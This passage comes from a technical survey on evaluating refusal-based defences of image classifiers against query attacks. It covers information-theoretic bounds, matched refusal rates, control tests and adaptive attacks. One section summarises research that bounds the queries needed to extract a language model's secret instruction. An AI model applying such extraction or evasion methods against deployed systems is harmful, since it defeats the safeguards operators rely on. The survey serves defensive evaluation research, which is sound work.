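The paper calls this a bound based on the entropy of the decision boundary, because s is small when training could produce many very different boundaries. The logarithm makes a strong guarantee hard to obtain. If the best rule works on only one classifier in a million, the theorem guarantees just 20 queries. A guarantee of 10,000 queries would require that no rule work on more than about one classifier in 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

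The paper derives bounds for two classical learning methods on artificial tasks, and two more general results. In the table, "of order m" means at least some fixed multiple of m.

| Learning method | Task | Minimum number of queries | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Two parallel line segments, about 2m training points | Of order m | Complete |
| Network with one quadratic layer | Two concentric spheres in d dimensions | Of order d | For a simplified error region; a conjecture for the network itself |
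| Any method with evenly spread errors | Any two separable classes | log₂(a/(3·C·e)) | Complete |
| Any method with a random layer added | Two classes separated by a distance g | Of order g/(√d·ε) | Complete |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training point. On the two line segments, it errs where the gap between training points on one segment is so long that the closest training point is on the other segment. Gaps far apart are nearly independent, so an attacker who finds one learns almost nothing about the rest. To come close to the best possible attack, the attacker therefore needs a number of queries proportional to m.

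If the learner instead fits a straight line between the segments, the attacker can find the line with two bisections, however many training points there are. Both classifiers may be accurate on ordinary data, but the straight line is much easier to learn about through queries.

The theorem counts the queries needed for a rule that covers all images at once, so these totals are not comparable with the usual per-image query budget. In the nearest-neighbour example, the number of gaps also grows with m, so a bound of order m is consistent with a few queries for each vulnerable point. An attacker targeting one photograph could succeed with far fewer queries than the bound. The paper mentions the number of queries needed to attack a single given point as a separate question and doesn't bound it.

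The quadratic network separates an inner sphere of radius 1 from an outer one of radius 1.3. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. About d² numbers describe it completely, so the researchers expect an attack with about d² queries to succeed. Their lower bound of order d relies on the symmetry of the spheres, which makes the network's errors equally likely to point in any direction, so the attacker has to find the right one. They prove the bound for an error region shaped like a single cap on the sphere and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack.

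The third bound in the table increases with accuracy. In it, e is the classifier's ordinary error rate and a is the share of images that have an adversarial example within the budget. The bound requires that, over the random choice of training set, each possible image is misclassified with a probability of at most C·e, even after a perturbation. With C = 1, e = 1% and a = 50%, the bound is five queries. Earlier experiments on the concentric spheres produced a quadratic network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ that an attacker could still fool on half of the points. Even at that error rate, the bound is only 64 queries.

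The last bound applies to a defence that an operator can add to any two-class classifier. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, and adds a random division of the input space. The defence at most doubles the ordinary error rate. But for an image with d = 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so a guarantee covering 10,000 queries would require a perturbation budget about 3.9 million times smaller than the distance between the classes, apart from an unspecified constant.

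### How much an answer can reveal

The counting argument also applies to classifiers that return more than yes or no. If each query has K possible answers, an attacker with q queries can distinguish K^q cases, and the bound shrinks by a factor of log₂ K. If the classifier either returns one of 1,000 labels or refuses to answer, K is 1,001 and the bound is about ten times smaller. If it returns 1,000 probabilities of 32 bits each, a single answer could in principle carry 32,000 bits, so the argument guarantees almost nothing.

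By this measure, refusing has a drawback because it raises the maximum information in an answer near the boundary between two classes from one bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But it also leaves fewer images that count as successful attacks, so s may become smaller. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

A similar idea underlies the bound proposed by Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a study of attacks on language models. The attacker wants to learn a hidden property T, such as a secret instruction given to the model. Each reply leaks at most I bits about T, where I is the mutual information between the reply and T. If the attacker will accept a probability β of being wrong, the paper's bound is

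number of queries ≥ log₂(1/β)/I

As printed, the formula can't be right for every target. Suppose T is the result of a coin toss and one reply reveals it. Then I is one bit and a single query is enough for any β, but the formula requires ten for β = 0.001. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which for a yes-or-no target gives only (H(T) − h(β))/I, where H(T) is the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits and h(β) is the uncertainty that an error rate of β allows. For the coin toss, this correctly gives one query. The paper also derives a bound for K equally likely possibilities, ((1 − β)·log₂ K − 1)/I, which doesn't have this problem.

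The experiments support the leakage part of the formula. On seven language models, halving the information in each reply roughly doubled the number of queries that adaptive attackers needed. They needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer's text and about 100 when they also saw logits. Attacks on image classifiers likewise tend to be faster with scores than with labels alone. But Kaneko and Baldwin didn't test image classifiers, and an attacker looking for one misclassified photograph doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden string. To apply the bound to images, someone would first have to show how many bits about the classifier such an attacker needs.

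### When a classifier has to be able to refuse

None of these bounds shows that a classifier needs to refuse. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) prove that it does, for a different kind of attacker, in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker already knows the network, the image and its true label, so they don't limit queries. They restrict only the direction of the attacker's change.

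A deep network first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer assigns a class to those features. A tiny change to the image can move the features a long way. Balcan and colleagues study an extreme case in which the attacker can move the features any distance, but only within a random subspace with few dimensions, such as a line.

Under these rules, every classifier that always answers is vulnerable on at least one class. A ball in feature space can be made so large that the features of nearly all images lie close to its centre, relative to its radius. The classifier must divide the whole ball among its classes, so at least one class gets no more than half of the volume. A random point in the ball therefore lies outside that class's region at least half the time. An attacker can pick a nearly random point in the ball by starting from an image and going the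 right distance in a random direction. For almost every image of that class, this attack succeeds nearly half the time or more, however well separated the classes are.

A classifier that can refuse avoids this problem because it can leave most of the space without a label. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule: the classifier returns the label of the closest training image if its features are within a distance t, and refuses otherwise. The attacker then has to land within t of a training image from another class. If that image is at a distance D, the share of directions that lead close enough to it is of order (t/D)^(n−1), where n is the number of features. For 512 features and t/D = 1/2, (t/D)^(n−1) is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. For a random line, the theorem limits the attacker's success probability to

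m · (c·t/D)^(n−1)

where m is the number of training images, c is a constant and D is now the distance to the nearest training image of another class. The bound requires t to be much smaller than D, so the classes have to be well separated. A second theorem limits refusals of clean images, provided that the training images are dense enough for most new images to have a neighbour within t.

The researchers tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with features from a ResNet-18 trained by contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes the others apart. For each image, they drew a random line and calculated exactly whether any point on it would succeed. The table shows results, in percent, for the version trained with class labels. "Filtered" means they first deleted training images within t of an image from another class.

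| Rule | Clean images: wrong | Clean images: refused | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear final layer, never refuses | 5.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Nearest neighbour, t = 3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, t = 2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, t = 2, filtered | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, t = 3, filtered | 1.9 | 10.6 | 2.8 |

The unfiltered rule with t = 2 refused almost no clean images and cut the error under attack from 100% to about a third. Filtering reduced the error to 4.8% and raised refusals to 3.3%. But the unfiltered results are far from the tiny probabilities in the example, so the classes are evidently not as well separated as the theorem requires. When the features were trained without class labels, they separated the classes less well, and the filtered rule with t = 2 refused 49.9% of clean images, with an error under attack of 3.1%.

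This result doesn't support rejecting images with low output probabilities. In an ordinary network, each logit is a linear function of the features. If the attacker moves the features a distance u along a direction v, the logit of class k changes by u·(w_k·v), where w_k is the list of weights for that class. Except in a tie, the class with the largest w_k·v gets nearly all the probability far along the line in one direction, and the class with the smallest gets it far along the line in the other. At least one of these two classes is wrong, and its probability eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

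An attacker in this model therefore always defeats abstention based on output probabilities. Balcan and colleagues make the same point about refusals based on distance from a linear boundary. The nearest-neighbour rule gets its protection from refusing images whose features are far from those of all the training images, including images that an ordinary network would classify with great confidence. Real attackers are less restricted in one respect, since they can look for pixel changes that move the features in a useful direction.

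### Refusing after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues let the attacker inspect the classifier and then submit any images, with no perturbation budget. An operator who fixes the refusal rule in advance, such as a probability threshold, can't guarantee a low error rate against this attacker. If the attacker finds one mistake that the classifier doesn't refuse, submitting it repeatedly can make every answer wrong.

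The Rejectron algorithm collects a whole batch of test images before deciding which ones to refuse. It searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with the original on all the training images but disagrees with it on many test images. It then refuses every test image on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such alternative remains. If an attacker fills the batch with images that the original misclassifies, there is an alternative for Rejectron to find, because the correct labelling is one.

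The guarantee applies to two-class problems in which the correct labelling belongs to a known family of functions. Let d be the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can produce, and suppose there are n training images and n test images. Then, with probability 1 − δ, two quantities are both at most

√((2d/n)·log 2n + (1/n)·log(1/δ))

The limit applies to both the share of test images that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of ordinary images that it would refuse. With d = 10 and a million images in each set, it is about 2%. This is a strong result for a classifier that faces arbitrary inputs, but it still allows up to 20,000 wrong answers, and a query attacker needs only one. An online service also has to answer each query as it arrives, before it has a batch to examine.

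## Whether the benefit remains when both models refuse equally often

A classifier that refuses every image can't be fooled, but it is useless. Attack success may therefore fall only because the classifier answers less often. Al Makdah and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes. If the decision boundary stays fixed and the region of refused images grows, the adversarial error (the share of attacked images that the classifier answers wrongly) always falls, and the nominal error (the share of clean images that it gets wrong or refuses) always rises. This happens because the larger region replaces some wrong answers to attacked images, and some correct answers to clean ones, with refusals.

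The theorem holds wherever the added refusal region lies, as long as the region contains some clean and some attacked images. Even a badly placed region lowers the adversarial error, so a lower error alone is not evidence for refusing low-confidence images in particular.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why it helps to compare defences at equal nominal error. Each image is a single positive number x. The two classes are equally common and follow exponential distributions with rates 1.5 and 0.5, which the attacker shifts to 1.2 and 0.7. A classifier that never refuses has a nominal error of 31% and, by the paper's formulas, an adversarial error of 40%. If the operator refuses values around the boundary until the nominal error reaches 41%, the adversarial error falls to about 30%. If the operator instead refuses the smallest values of x, where the classifier is most confident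 in the first class, the same rise in nominal error lowers the adversarial error only to 35%. Both rules look like defences when compared with a classifier that never refuses, but refusing values around the boundary lowers the adversarial error about twice as much for the same nominal error.

### Which refusals to match

The two models should be compared at the same clean refusal rate, because that is how often they refuse ordinary customers. The test's two other refusal figures are results, so they should be allowed to differ.

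A classifier may refuse a much larger share of an attacker's queries than of clean images. Decision-based attackers search near the decision boundary, so a threshold that refuses 5% of clean images might refuse half of HopSkipJump's queries. The defence is supposed to work by refusing these queries, so forcing two models to refuse the same share of them would remove the effect that the test is meant to measure.

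The other is how often the classifier refuses the image that the attacker finally submits. Researchers disagree about how to count these refusals. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) counts an image as robust only if the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly under every possible attack. A classifier that refused every attacked image would score zero on this measure, but its attack success rate would also be 0%, the best possible result. A test should report both figures, because an operator of a medical system may care about refusals forced by an attacker almost as much as about wrong answers.

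### Setting the thresholds

Two models with the same threshold can refuse at different rates. In Al Makdah and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.95, the steepest classifier refused a tenth of the input space and the smoothest refused about nine tenths.

To make two models refuse equally often, the researcher runs both on the same held-out clean images and sets each model's threshold at the same quantile of the highest class probability it assigns to each image. For a clean refusal rate of 5%, τ might be 0.31 for one model and 0.74 for the other.

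Temperature scaling can make a network appear harder to attack only because the network refuses more clean images at the same τ. Matching by quantile also removes this false advantage.

The held-out sample has to be fairly large. If researchers choose a threshold that refuses a fraction r of n held-out images, the refusal rate on new images has a standard deviation of about √(r(1 − r)/n). For a target of 5%, using 1,000 images could leave the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, while using 10,000 narrows the range to between 4.6% and 5.4%. Researchers can't also use the attack-test images to set the threshold, but they should report the refusal rate on those images as a check.

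Comparing two models at a single refusal rate may favour one by luck, since a defence can be better at 2% and worse at 10%. It is safer to report attack success at several rates, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20%, and draw the results as a curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, similarly asks researchers whose defences refuse images to report the effect on clean accuracy, and suggests a curve showing how accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* deliberately leaves out most of such a curve, because refusing many images that the network classifies correctly would be unacceptable in practice. That is a good reason to concentrate on low refusal rates, but it doesn't justify reporting only one.

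*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proposes a different curve, from which readers can work out the total loss under whichever penalty for refusals they choose. It complements a curve over refusal rates but can't replace one, because an operator has to know how many customers will get no answer.

### How dropping uncertain images lowers the score

Suppose a researcher tests an undefended network on 1,000 images. The network is uncertain about 200 of them, and the attack succeeds on all 200. It is confident about the other 800, and the attack succeeds on 680 of those, or 85%. The attack therefore succeeds on 880 of the 1,000 images, or 88%.

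Suppose a defence refuses the 200 uncertain images and does nothing else. If the researcher counts only the images that the classifier still answers, the attack success rate is 680 out of 800, or 85%, which is an improvement of three points. If the researcher keeps all 1,000 images in the count and treats the 200 refusals as failed attacks, the rate drops to 68%. The defence has protected nothing in either case, because the images that still get an answer are as vulnerable as before. The owners of the other 200 images no longer get an answer, and an attacker might still push some of those images into a wrong class with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

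The same effect raises scores in tests that involve no attacker. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) tests a model that chooses between "yes", "no" and "to be decided". The model's macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, rose from 0.825 to 0.863 when the researchers left out the 10% of cases about which it was least confident. The model hadn't changed, and the researchers warn that the two scores are not directly comparable.

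There is a limit to how much selection can explain. Let S be the attack success rate on all images with no defence, and r the share that the defence refuses. The success rate on the remaining images is lowest if the attack would have succeeded on every refused image, so selection alone can't bring it below

(S − r)/(1 − r)

With S = 88% and r = 20%, the limit is 85%, so the example above is the extreme case. With r = 5%, the limit is 87.4%, so a defence with a reported rate of 75% must do more than drop images. Selection matters more when the attack is weaker. With S = 40% and r = 20%, selection alone could lower the reported rate to 25%.

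A total over all images can also hide real protection. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule left an adversarial error of 29.2% with γ* = 4/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. If the classifier measured distances exactly, all of those errors would come from images that it refused or misclassified before the attack, because an attacker with this budget can't push a correctly answered image across the refusal band. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reporting attack success separately for images that the classifier answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused before the attack.

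Two models that refuse equally often may not refuse the same images. If each refuses 5%, the set that both answer could be from 90% to 95% of the total. A comparison between, say, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one should therefore include attack success rates on the images that both models answer correctly, as well as on each model's own set.

### Three controls

Refusal rates are harder to match for output-probability abstention than for other defences, because the undefended network never refuses and giving it the same threshold turns it into the defended one. Matching is straightforward when both networks have thresholds, but to find out what the threshold itself does, a researcher has to add its effects one at a time, which can be done with three control tests.

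In the same-images control, the researcher attacks the undefended network but scores it only on the clean images that the defended version would answer. Any difference between this rate and the undefended network's rate on all images is due to selection. In the example with 1,000 images, the control gives 85%, the same rate as the defended network, which shows that the defence's apparent benefit comes from selection.

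In the final-check control, the network answers every query during the search, and the threshold applies only to the finished image. The attacker has to continue past the first wrong label and aim for a wrong class with a probability of at least τ. An unmodified HopSkipJump finishes almost exactly on the decision boundary, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject nearly all of its results, and the defence would look almost perfect only because the attacker had stopped too early. With a suitable attacker, the drop from the same-images control to this one shows how much harder it is to find a confident mistake than any mistake. The further drop to the fully defended network shows what refusals during the search contribute. That contribution could be negative, since a label-only attacker learns something from a refusal that it would not learn from an ordinary label.

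In the random-refusal control, the network ignores the image and refuses each query with probability r, independently of all the others. If the attacker submits the same image up to k times, the chance of getting at least one answer is

1 − r^k

With r = 20%, three submissions are enough to get an answer 99.2% of the time. On average the attacker needs 1/(1 − r) submissions per answer, so a budget of 10,000 queries yields about 8,000 answers. A researcher can therefore estimate the result of this control without a new experiment, by looking up how often the attack succeeds on the undefended network after 8,000 queries. For Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50, which needed a median of 11 queries, losing about 2,000 answers would hardly matter.

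The random-refusal control is worth running at two values of r. Setting r to the clean refusal rate shows whether the threshold works any better than refusing the same share of customers' queries at random. The control can also show whether it matters which queries are refused, if r is set to the share of attack queries that the threshold refused. If the threshold refused 60% of 10,000 attack queries, the attacker would still get about 4,000 answers. If the attack then succeeded much less often than it does with 4,000 queries to the undefended model, that would mean that the threshold withholds the most useful answers or makes the final image harder to find. The final-check control can distinguish between these two explanations.

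The following invented results, for the 1,000 images in the example, show how to read the controls together.

| Test | Images scored | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | All 1,000 | 88 |
| Undefended (same-images control) | 800 | 85 |
| Random refusal, at the rate the attacker met | 800 | 83 |
| Threshold on the final image only | 800 | 74 |
| Threshold on every query | 800 | 62 |

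The defence seems to lower attack success by 26 points. Three of those points come from selection, 11 from requiring the final mistake to be confident, and 12 from refusals during the search. Losing queries lowers the success rate by only two points on its own, so most of the 12 would come from the kind of query that the threshold refuses. If the last two rates had both been 74%, refusals during the search would have had no effect.

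### How large a difference has to be

Many of these differences are small compared with the sampling error of a typical test. When a researcher attacks two models on separate samples of n images and both success rates are close to p, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 85% and n = 1,000 images per model, the standard error of the difference between the two models' rates is 1.6 percentage points. Chance alone then produces differences of up to about 3 points in 95% of tests, so the drop from 88% to 85% could be due to chance. With 100 images per model, a common number in tests of label-only attacks, the limit is about 10 points. Detecting a difference of one point would take nearly 10,000 images per model.

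Using the same images for both models usually helps a great deal, because most of the variation comes from some images being easier to attack than others. The researcher counts b, the images on which the attack succeeds only against the undefended model, and c, those on which it succeeds only against the defended one. Images with the same outcome on both models cancel out. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

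√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose b = 40 and c = 10 out of 1,000 images. The difference is again 3 points, but the standard error is now only 0.7 points. If the defence had no effect, a split of 50 images at least this uneven would occur about once in 40,000 tests.

Pairing helps less if the outcomes on the two models are unrelated. With success rates of 88% and 85%, b would then be about 132 and c about 102, and the standard error would be 1.5 points, hardly better than with separate samples. Attacks such as Square Attack also make random choices, so two runs against the same model can succeed on different images. Repeating each attack with several random seeds shows how much of b and c is due to this randomness.

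### How published tests have handled refusals

No published study appears to have compared defended and undefended ImageNet-scale classifiers under query attack when both refuse the same share of clean images. Existing studies limit refusals, leave them out of the attack test, or match refusal rates only on small images.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that limits refusals on clean images. Entrants build a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers may submit any photograph that human judges agree clearly shows one of the two. The classifier may refuse as many of the attackers' images as it likes, but a single wrong answer defeats it. To stop entrants from refusing everything, the rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images, of which the classifier may refuse at most 20%. This rule suits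 a contest whose goal is no mistakes at all, but it wouldn't be enough for comparing two imperfect defences, because one could refuse 1% of clean images and the other 19%.

The warm-up round of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* came closer to matching refusal rates. Its public leaderboard gives every model's accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning with 20% of images refused. The organisers chose a fixed set of attacks, including two query attacks: SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, and Boundary Attack, which uses only its predicted labels.

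| Model | Clean images | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle photographs | 98.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Leaving out a fifth of the images barely helped the two undefended ResNets. This discouraging result is probably the most relevant one for plain abstention on large photographs. However, the task has only two classes, and the Boundary Attack figures come from 100 images. The warm-up also required each model to return two logits, so the attackers apparently met no refusals during the search, as in the final-check control.

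The leaderboard doesn't state whether the 80% refers to clean or attacked images. The Boundary Attack results suggest attacked images, because that attack, like HopSkipJump, produces images close to the decision boundary, and a threshold set on clean images should have refused most of them. If the organisers did score the most confident 80% of attacked images, they fixed the refusal rate on those images at 20% when it should have been free to vary. A model that correctly refused every attack would have got no credit for it.

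The high scores at the bottom of the table are also weak evidence, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues show that a very simple defence, which adds noise to the image and returns only 0 or 1 for each class, completely stops both query attacks without making the classifier more robust. The open contest should have provided a better test. In April 2020 the organisers were still checking the entry that claimed to solve the warm-up and preparing the contest itself, according to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of July 2024, nobody had changed the code since September 2020.

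Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, removed refusals from their attack tests. One of their privacy attacks, model inversion, uses returned labels to reconstruct a typical face of someone the network has learned to recognise. Their defence classifies many noisy copies of each image and returns the majority label. The usual version of this method refuses when the majority isn't clear enough, but Jin and colleagues made it always return a label. Otherwise the attack might fail simply for lack of answers, which they call a "trivial defense".

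Their separate test on health records shows why they had to switch off refusals in the face test. The health-records test allowed refusals, and with 1,000 noisy copies per query the refusal rate rose from 0.09% at the lowest noise level to 8.12% at the highest. If the face test had allowed refusals too, stronger noise would probably have caused more of them, making it hard to separate the effect of the refusals from that of the noise. With refusals switched off, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. Refusals can't explain this difference because neither the defended nor the undefended network refused any queries, but for the same reason the result can't show what refusing would have added.

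Jin and colleagues also compared their method, a majority vote, with random disturbance that left customers with about the same accuracy, a comparison similar to the random-refusal control. Replacing 1 label in 20 with a random wrong one gave an accuracy of 95.4% and left the attack's success rate at 71%. The majority vote gave an accuracy of 95.0% and reduced the success rate to 17%. Random disturbance was almost useless here, although the attacker was reconstructing faces and not searching for an adversarial example.

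*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* comes closest to a matched comparison under attack. Its method, CCAT, trains a network to become less confident as an adversarial change grows, until it gives every class the same probability at the edge of the perturbation budget. The researchers compared CCAT with ordinary and adversarially trained networks, setting each network's threshold so that it refused at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Like CCAT, the adversarially trained network learned from equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The table gives the error on attacked images that passed the threshold, using the worst result across all attacks for each image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

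| Network | SVHN, error (%) | CIFAR-10, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| CCAT | 39.1 | 68.4 |

When both networks refused the same share of correctly classified images, training for refusal (CCAT) did better than adversarial training on SVHN's house numbers and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 test images, both differences are too large to be explained by chance. CCAT did much better against kinds of change that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 2, its error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the adversarially trained network. Thresholds that refused up to 2% and 5% of correctly classified images brought only slight improvements.

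The match is only approximate, because it leaves out clean images that the network gets wrong. Calculated from the error rates before and after thresholding, refusals on CIFAR-10 were about 2% of all clean images for the ordinary network, 2.3% for the adversarially trained one and 4.6% for CCAT. CCAT had a higher error on CIFAR-10 even though it refused twice as many images. On SVHN, CCAT and the adversarially trained network both refused just under 2%, so a difference in refusals can't explain the 17-point gap between them.

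This comparison shows which training method benefits more from a threshold, but not how much the threshold itself protects any one network from query attacks. The main results combine white-box and query attacks and don't include a version in which the threshold applies only to the final image.

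## Whether the benefit remains when the attacker knows of the defence

Every attack success rate in a published test is a lower bound on the rate the best possible attack would achieve. The gap is small for an undefended network, where Square Attack already succeeds on nearly every image. But if the measured rate on a defended network is 20%, the best possible attack's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Testing with a weak attack therefore usually exaggerates the defence's benefit.

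An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, narrows this gap. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Markov Games*, divide adaptation into two parts: giving the attack a way around the defence, and tuning all of its settings to the system it faces. On CIFAR-10, they gave BAGS, a label-only random search, 5,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 budget of 3, and required it to produce one particular wrong label. With its default settings, BAGS succeeded on 5% of 100 images, although the network had no defence. After automatic tuning, it succeeded on 100%. A useless defence added to this network could therefore have appeared 95% robust if tested with the default settings.

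### What a test of a refusing classifier has to include

Attacks written for classifiers that always answer need three changes before they can fairly test output-probability abstention.

The attacker used to test the defence has to learn from refusals, as in the earlier bisection example. If the attack program stops at a refusal or discards the refused query, a flaw in the program will look like a benefit of the defence.

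The attacker also has to continue past the first wrong label until the wrong class has a probability of at least τ. Ali and colleagues measured the effect of extra confidence in a related setting, where the final image had to stay misclassified after one last alteration. The attack succeeded on 13.5% of 200 ImageNet photographs when it stopped at the first wrong label, and on 21.0% when it kept raising the wrong class's probability.

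Finally, the test needs both score-based and decision-based attacks, because refusals hinder score-based searches more than decision-based ones. An image should count as vulnerable if either attack succeeds on it, since averaging the two success rates would model an attacker who chooses between the methods at random.

The attack should also reach a 100% success rate when the ℓ∞ budget is 1, unless the classifier refuses everything or never gives a confident wrong answer. At that budget the attacker can turn the original into any valid image, including an ordinary photograph of another class that the classifier labels with high confidence. If the success rate levels off at, say, 60%, the attack is failing to find images that certainly exist, and its results at small budgets are weak evidence about the defence.

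### Reporting success and cost

Many papers report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only, which can make a good defence look harmful. Suppose a researcher attacks ten images, with at most 10,000 queries for each. On the undefended network every attack succeeds, after 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 100, 200, 600, 1,500 and 2,500 queries. On the defended network only two attacks succeed, after 10 and 20 queries. The reported mean falls from 500 queries to 15, even though the defence stopped eight of the ten attacks.

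| Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Mean queries over successful attacks | 500 | 15 |
| Images fooled within 100 queries | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Images fooled within 2,500 queries | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Median queries, counting failures as more than 10,000 | 70 | more than 10,000 |

By the first measure, the defended network seems 33 times easier to attack, because the mean leaves out the eight images that the defence protected. This happens in real tests too. Square Attack succeeded quickly against the wide version of RLS, but on fewer than half of the photographs.

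The mean also depends on the query limit. With a limit of 100 queries, the mean for the undefended network would be 33 instead of 500. Counting each failed attack as having used every allowed query doesn't solve the problem, since the defended network's mean would then be about 8,000 with a limit of 10,000 queries and 80,000 with a limit of 100,000.

Plotting attack success against the number of queries avoids these problems. The count should include refused queries, since the attacker makes those too. Researchers should plot a curve for each of several values of ε and extend the query budget until the curves flatten, because a curve that is still rising at the last query means the test ended too soon.

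A flat curve can still mislead, because the attack may be stuck. The attack that Chen, Huang and colleagues ran against the linear version of AAA made almost no progress after the first 100 queries. Later researchers used an attack that took the defence into account and fooled the same kind of network on most images within 2,500 queries, though with a larger ε.

### An early re-test of nine defences

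Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, most of them from leading machine-learning conferences, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured each defence's gain as the percentage of adversarial images that the defended network handled correctly minus the percentage that an undefended network did. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points against every adaptive attack.

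In these attacks, the attacker used the defended classifier to label a set of training images, trained a substitute model on those labels, and built adversarial examples on the substitute, so they were not query attacks in the sense used here. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that search by query alone because small amounts of randomness were known to defeat them. That reason is weaker now that PopSkipJump can attack classifiers whose outputs are random.

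The two defences that did well on CIFAR-10 can both refuse an image. One, BUZz, passes an image through several networks, each with its own secret transformation, and refuses it unless all the networks agree. The BUZz-8 version gained 66.7 points against one common attack, but its clean accuracy fell by 17 points. Even if refusals caused that whole fall, dropping vulnerable images could explain only about 17 of the 66.7 points. The other, The Odds are Odd, tests how the logits change when it adds noise to the image, and gained 31.9 points.

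This is encouraging for refusal in general, but the attacker did not use the information in the refusals. Mahmood and colleagues left refused images out of the substitute's training set because the substitute had no class for them. They suggest that losing this data may have weakened the attack on BUZz-8. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack on nearly every defence improved when the attacker queried the defence first, but the attack on BUZz-8 did not. An attacker who made use of refusals might therefore do better than these results show. Both datasets also contain only small images.

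### Score-altering defences under adaptive attack

*Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026) re-tests AAA and input noise on ImageNet and proposes a replacement, DLD. Both versions of AAA change the returned margin along lines or smooth curves, so an attacker can find ranges where the returned margin consistently rises or consistently falls as the true margin rises. DLD breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches.

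Let L be the true gap between the two highest scores. The defence divides the possible gaps into intervals of width τ (here the interval width, not the refusal threshold). If b is the lower end of the interval that contains L, the returned gap is one of

high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low = b + hτ − h(L − b)

The position of L within the interval determines which branch the defence uses. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the defence switches branches every 0.12. The low branch turns a true gap of 4.5 into 0.45, while the high branch turns a true gap of 4.4 into 4.88. An attacker who has reached 4.5 and compares returned gaps will therefore reject the image at 4.4, even though it is better. Every smaller true gap in the same interval also gives a returned gap above 0.45, so the search is stuck until a single change carries it into the next interval. Searching for larger returned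 gaps helps only briefly, because the two branches then exchange roles.

The test used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries of Square Attack. The attacker could use four tactics: follow the returned margin as usual, reverse direction after getting stuck, accept apparently worse images at a fixed rate, or accept them at a decreasing rate. For each defence, the table gives the percentage of photographs misclassified, first under the usual tactic and then under whichever of the four worked best against that defence.

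| Defence | Wide ResNet-50: usual, best | RegNet-Y: usual, best | MaxViT-T: usual, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4, 98.4 | 96.9, 96.9 | 84.9, 84.9 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 46.7, 46.9 | 46.2, 46.2 | 27.0, 27.0 |
| AAA, linear | 26.6, 77.8 | 20.1, 82.5 | 8.1, 59.4 |
| AAA-sine | 47.6, 63.2 | 38.3, 58.5 | 29.5, 43.7 |
| DLD | 27.7, 39.1 | 23.6, 33.7 | 9.0, 18.6 |

Linear AAA had the lowest attack success on all three networks under the usual attack and the highest of any defence once the attacker adapted. DLD kept most, but not all, of its benefit. Input noise seems to have lost none of its benefit, but none of the four tactics averages repeated answers, which is the obvious response to noise. Averaging helped Square Attack considerably in Qin and colleagues' experiments, so the attack success figures for noise are probably too low.

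Each model should be tested with the attack that is strongest against it. The tactic that did best against DLD, which accepts worse images less and less often, succeeded on only 41.9% of photographs against the undefended Wide ResNet-50, because it wastes queries when the scores are unaltered. If both models had been tested with only that tactic, DLD would appear to lower attack success by 3 percentage points. With the best tactic for each, the reduction is 59 points.

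The paper also proves a bound for a randomised version of DLD that chooses the high branch with probability p. If no single step changes the true gap by more than s, and the gap starts at τ or more, the usual tactic succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

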